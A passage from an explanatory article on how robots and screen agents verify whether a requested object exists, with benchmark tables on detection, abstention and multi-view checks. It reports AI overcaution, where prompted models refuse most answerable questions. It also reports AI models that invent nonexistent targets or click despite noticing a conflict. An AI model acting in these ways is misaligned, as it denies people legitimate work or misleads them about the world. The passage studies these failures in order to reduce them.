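3. SAM 3 searches the five frames for the object. The system returns the frame with the highest score, or "absent" if SAM 3 finds nothing.
4. The language model gets both the captions and SAM 3's scores, and makes the final choice.

The ninth method skips retrieval and runs SAM 3 on every stored frame. The tests used eight apartment scenes from the ScanNet dataset, with 100 to 1,000 frames and 100 queries per scene. About 70% of the queries named a present object and 30% an absent one.

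| Retrieval | Choice of frame | Recall | Rejection rate | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Top result | 81.2% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP | Language model | 76.8% | 8.7% | 15.6% |
| CLIP | SAM 3 | 58.0% | 83.3% | 68.4% |
| CLIP | Language model and SAM 3 | 73.9% | 78.6% | 76.2% |
| Captions | Top result | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Captions | Language model | 76.8% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Captions | SAM 3 | 63.8% | 92.5% | 75.5% |
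| Captions | Language model and SAM 3 | 78.3% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| None | SAM 3 on every frame | 72.5% | 67.6% | 69.9% |

A language model that reads only captions rejects about 9% of absent queries. Captions never list everything, so the prompt lets the model infer unlisted objects. If a caption mentions a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, the model may conclude that there is dish soap. This keeps recall high but makes almost any household object seem present. Checking the pixels with SAM 3, whose presence score was designed to indicate whether an object is in the image, raises the rejection rate to between 78% and 93%.

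With caption retrieval, letting the language model overrule SAM 3 raises recall by 14.5 points but lowers rejection by 15 points. SAM 3 alone is the safer choice where a wrong object could be dangerous. But its recall was 17 to 19 points lower on descriptive queries such as "blue cup" or "backpack by the couch" than on short nouns, while the language model's recall was similar on both.

"Not here" can also mean that retrieval missed the object, since SAM 3 can only reject the five frames it receives. When Paul and colleagues searched for a poster titled "17 Equations", none of CLIP's top 20 frames showed it, while searching the captions ranked the right frame first. A robot using CLIP would have reported the poster absent without checking a frame that showed it.

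The stored frames are also out of date. Someone may have moved the mug since the tour, so when the robot finds a match in memory, it should go and look, then take a fresh picture before it grasps anything.

### Figures that do not fit the number of queries

Paul and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small wheeled robot, which collected about 450 frames from four rooms and their hallways in a campus building. Caption retrieval with SAM 3 had 85.7% recall and a 94.1% rejection rate. SAM 3 on every frame had the same recall but a 68.8% rejection rate. CLIP with SAM 3 had 61.9% recall and a 95.2% rejection rate.

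These rejection rates can't come from the stated 15 absent queries, where one error would give 93.3% and no errors would give 100%. The 94.1% rate fits 16 out of 17, and 95.2% fits 20 out of 21. The study may have also counted some failed searches for present objects, because each total that fits is no larger than 15 plus the number of present objects the method missed. The text does report one false positive on the 15 absent queries for captions with SAM 3, but even that result is compatible with an underlying false-detection rate as high as 28%.

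The ScanNet table has a similar problem. Eight scenes should give 800 queries, but the recalls all fit 69 queries for present objects, and the precision of the two top-result methods fits 100 queries in total. The ranking of the two most important methods still seems safe. The published precisions imply 3 wrong answers for captions with SAM 3 and 12 for SAM 3 on every frame. If 31 queries named absent objects, captions with SAM 3 rejected at least 28 of them, and SAM 3 on every frame rejected between 19 and 25.

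The speed advantage doesn't depend on these counts. On the robot's GTX 1080 Ti, an old consumer graphics card, SAM 3 takes about 0.4 seconds per frame, so five frames take 2 seconds and 450 take 3 minutes. Adding the language model brings a five-frame search to about 10 seconds.

### Why more frames bring more false detections

It may seem odd that SAM 3 rejects fewer absent queries when it checks every frame than when it checks five. But every extra frame is another chance for a false detection, and one is enough to produce a wrong answer. If each frame has a chance f of a false detection, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one in n frames is

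1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Chance per frame | 5 frames | 100 frames | 450 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |

A detector that seems excellent on single photographs can therefore be useless for searching a long recording. It can also be useless for a robot that stops at the first box above its threshold, as ROAM does when searching a room.

The formula overstates how fast the risk grows, because frames from one tour are correlated. If SAM 3 mistakes a kettle for the target object in one frame, it will probably do so again in the next, which shows the same kettle from almost the same place. Thirty such frames add little to the chance of at least one error, and less than a view of a new corner of the kitchen would.

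In the ScanNet results, false detections rose much less with more frames than independence would predict. With caption retrieval, 7.5% of absent queries got a false detection from five frames. If those frames were independent, f would be about 1.6%, and 100 frames would give a false detection for 79% of absent queries. Running SAM 3 on every frame gave one for only 32.4%, although every scene had at least 100 frames. One reason is that the frames are correlated. Another is that retrieval picks the five frames most similar to the query, which are more likely than average to contain something misleading.

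A developer should therefore measure false detections per complete search. Scaling up the rate from single photographs gives the wrong answer, and so does assuming a long search is as safe as a short one.

### Looking again at the same candidate

Extra frames are more useful when the robot uses them to check a candidate it has already found. *IntentNav* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a target only if the detector reports it in at least two of the last three frames. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a false detection, the rule lowers the chance to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The rule helps much less when an error persists across frames. If all three show the same misleading kettle from the same angle, the chance stays close to 10%.

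The views should therefore differ. *ZONDA* (2026) describes a robot that scores its views of each candidate by detection confidence, the candidate's size and its distance from the image edge. The robot then sends the best near and far views together to a VLM. The near view shows detail and the far view shows the surroundings, which helps the VLM reject a small radio that the detector has labelled a TV.

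*CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses its verifier's answer to decide when the robot should move. The verifier is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". In the training data, a view counts as uncertain if the candidate covers less than 2% of the picture, fills less than 40% of its own box, or is more than 3 metres away on average. The robot can change all of these conditions by moving. A low confidence score is a poor substitute for the "uncertain" label, since a VLM can assign high confidence to a distant sofa that it has mistaken for a bed.

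During a search, the system works as follows:

1. It tracks the candidate from frame to frame, and keeps up to four views that differ enough from each other.
2. The VLM judges each view, and a small network combines the verdicts.
3. After "yes" the robot stops at the object, and after "no" it resumes the search.
4. After "uncertain" it moves towards the candidate, adding new views until the verdict changes.
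5. If the verdict is still uncertain within 1 metre, the system takes the likelier of "yes" and "no".

The table shows how this changed VLFM, an existing navigation system, in 1,000 simulated searches. All figures are shares of the searches.

| Rule for stopping | Stopped at a wrong object | Rejected or abandoned the target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own | 19.4% | 13.8% | 63.6% |
| Yes or no, from GPT-4o mini | 11.2% | 12.1% | 64.9% |
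| Yes or no, from a local VLM | 13.6% | 14.2% | 64.4% |
| Three verdicts, without approaching | 8.7% | 15.1% | 65.3% |
| Three verdicts, approaching when uncertain | 6.4% | 9.3% | 66.1% |

If the robot can answer "uncertain" but doesn't move closer, it stops at fewer wrong objects but loses more real targets. Moving closer improves both. The share of successful searches rises by only 2.5 points, because many searches that no longer end at a wrong object fail later, when the robot runs out of steps or collides with something. For a robot that grasps what it finds, an unfinished search is still clearly better than a wrong object.

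The benefit is smaller for systems that already combine several views. CLOSER raised success by up to 4.9 points in simpler systems, but by only 0.7 to 1.8 points in ApexNav, which already combines views. *ERA* (2026) reports an even smaller effect. Removing its final multi-view checks lowered success from 70.1% to 69.8%, while removing the step that corrects a candidate's position lowered it by 1.9 points.

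Step 5 should change when the robot works in a home. If the robot is close to an object and still can't tell whether it is the red mug, it should show the person a picture and ask.

### Planners that rarely decline

In many robots, a VLM plans from the instruction and the camera image, so it can ignore a detector's correct "absent". RoboAbstention, a May 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues, tests whether such planners decline when they should. It has 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline, based on 1,250 robot images. Some name missing objects or could refer to several objects. Others are impossible or contradictory, or require a sense the robot lacks, such as smell.

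| Planner | Missing object | Several matching objects | All 6,069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 6.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 2.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the only one of the six models that was built for robots, declines less than half as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The missing objects were also easy cases, because the model that described the pictures had to propose objects that would be surprising in the scene, such as a rubber duck on a desk. The models would probably decline less often for near matches like the blue mug.

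GPT-5.4's most common failure was picking one of several possible targets without asking, which happened in 964 cases. In another 430, it invented a target that wasn't in the picture. More reasoning made the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini less likely to decline requests for missing objects. It declined 12.7% of them without reasoning and 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

Yeke and colleagues got planners to decline far more often by improving the prompt. They told the planner that declining is a valid response, listed the situations that call for it, and added an example of each. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 93.6%, up from 18.2%, and GPT-5.4 Mini declined 88.6%, up from 15.4%.

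However, the benchmark contains no valid instructions, so it can't measure how often the prompted planner refuses an instruction it should follow. The scoring also counts "I would first scan the area to locate it" as declining. Scanning is the right response to a missing mug when the robot has seen only one side of the kitchen, and a flat refusal would be premature.

### What a cautious prompt can cost

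*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces AbstainEQA, a benchmark that pairs 1,636 answerable questions about indoor scenes with 1,636 that a robot should decline. Some of the unanswerable questions assume something false, such as that there is a teddy bear on a bed. Without special prompting, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, while people declined 91.2%.

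A short instruction to abstain when necessary raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 28.6% to 75.9%. But the share of its refusals that were correct fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, which implies that it went from declining about 9% of the answerable questions to about 58%. In tests where the robot explored the scene itself, a more detailed prompt made another system decline 99.5% of the unanswerable questions and nearly all of the answerable ones.

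After fine-tuning, the model declined 83% of unanswerable questions at 89% precision, but a version trained on text alone did about as well. The model had learned which wordings usually go with unanswerable questions. A developer can check for this by replacing the pictures with unrelated ones. If the refusals hardly change, they don't depend on what the robot sees.

Prompting doesn't always do this much harm. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. They edited valid instructions so that the screen no longer supported them, for example by asking for a red button when every visible button is blue. The agent should then end the task and report the conflict. The table shows the effect of prompting the agent to verify the instruction first.

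| Agent | Valid instructions carried out | Unsupported instructions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% → 76.2% | 1.1% → 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% → 67.2% | 11.5% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% → 76.6% | 7.4% → 36.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% → 84.2% | 0.2% → 0.8% |

The first three agents improve greatly and lose little or nothing on valid instructions. AgentCPM-GUI, a specialised agent, hardly responds to the prompt. Some agents mention the conflict in their reasoning and click anyway, as the largest Qwen3-VL did when it boxed the wrong child.

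Huang and colleagues address this mismatch in models with public weights. They compute the typical difference between the model's internal states for valid and for conflicting instructions. When a new instruction produces a state similar to those for conflicting instructions, the software adds a vector that makes the model more likely to end the task. Combined with the prompt, this method raised the share of unsupported instructions on which Qwen3-VL-32B ended the task to 71.4%, while the model still carried out 76.4% of the valid ones.

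### When the button isn't on the screen

Screen agents also need to distinguish what is visible from what exists. A "Save draft" button may be outside the visible part of a page, either further down or inside a menu. An agent that gets an empty answer should scroll or open the menu before reporting that the button doesn't exist.

LookAgain uses the kind of second look that helps robots. It marks a proposed click and has the model examine a close-up before committing. Zhang and colleagues found that it took more looks for smaller targets, where a close-up adds the most detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited without any training, but Qwen3-VL-8B did not. A developer who uses a strong model through an API can therefore try LookAgain by changing only the software around the model.

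LookAgain's 8B version refused more of OSWorld-G's impossible instructions than its 32B version did, but the benchmark has only 54 of them, alongside 510 possible ones, according to *MEGA-GUI* (2025). The two refusal rates correspond to 31 and 27 instructions, and a difference of four is weak evidence about the effect of model size. Both versions still miss many impossible instructions, so the software should require a person to confirm any click it can't undo.

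### The red mug request from start to finish

Suppose a person says, "Bring me the red mug from the kitchen." The scores in the log below are invented. The detector's threshold is low, at 0.25, because a verifier checks every box.

| Step | Check and result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the request | One particular object, "red mug", in the kitchen | Search memory |
| 2. Search memory | SAM 3 accepts one of five frames, score 0.71, taken 40 minutes ago at the counter | Drive to the counter |
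| 3. Detect | Box A, 0.48, behind the bread; box B, 0.41, next to the kettle | Verify both |
| 4. Verify | A is uncertain, because only a handle is visible; B is a blue mug, so no | Move to see behind the bread |
| 5. Detect and verify again | A is a red mug, 0.83; box C, newly visible, is another red mug, 0.79 | Count the matches |
| 6. Count | Two matches; nothing said earlier settles the choice | Ask "The striped one or the plain one?" |
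| 7. Read the answer | "Striped", which fits only C | Approach C |
| 8. Check before the grasp | A new close-up shows a striped red mug inside the box, and the depth reading fits a mug | Grasp |
| 9. Check after the grasp | The camera shows the striped mug in the gripper | Deliver it |

A simpler system with a threshold of 0.45 and no verifier would have driven the gripper towards a handle behind the bread. A system whose verifier could answer only "yes" or "no" might have rejected the handle and reported the mug missing. A system that fetched the first red mug it confirmed would have brought the plain one.

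Now suppose there is no red mug in the kitchen. The memory search returns nothing, or the mug has gone from the counter since the tour. The robot checks the counter, the table and the sink, and the verifier rejects every box. The robot can then say, "I didn't find a red mug on the counter, on the table or by the sink. I haven't looked in the dishwasher. There is a blue mug next to the kettle." The person then knows where the robot looked and where it didn't, and can decide whether the blue mug will do.

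For each step, the log should keep the picture, the exact query, all boxes and scores, the verifier's answer, the thresholds and the model versions. *RoboFind* (2026) takes a similar approach with a four-legged robot that finds personal belongings for people with little or no sight. The robot treats each stop as a candidate to verify and resumes its search if verification fails. The researchers log every navigation, verification, recovery and termination event together with the robot's path. Such a log lets a developer tell whether a wrong "not found" came from the detector, the verifier or a missing instruction to open a cupboard.

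### Acceptance tests

These tests should run on the complete system, in rooms not used for tuning. As in calibration, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 59 independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

1. Put the red mug on the counter and make the request, then remove the mug and repeat it. Report recall and rejection rate separately.
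2. Leave only a blue mug and a red bowl. The robot should fetch neither.
3. Put out two different red mugs. The robot should ask which one to bring, and should fetch one without asking if the request is for "a red mug".
4. Hide the mug behind the bread so that only the handle shows. The robot should move before it decides.
5. Move the mug after the memory tour. The robot should not grasp whatever has taken its place.
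6. Ask for an object that is in another room. The log should show that the robot entered the named room and covered its surfaces before it reported "not found".
7. Mix in ordinary requests that the robot can carry out, and count how many it refuses or answers with a needless question.
8. Block the way to the counter. The robot should stop at its time limit and report an unfinished search, without claiming that the mug is absent.
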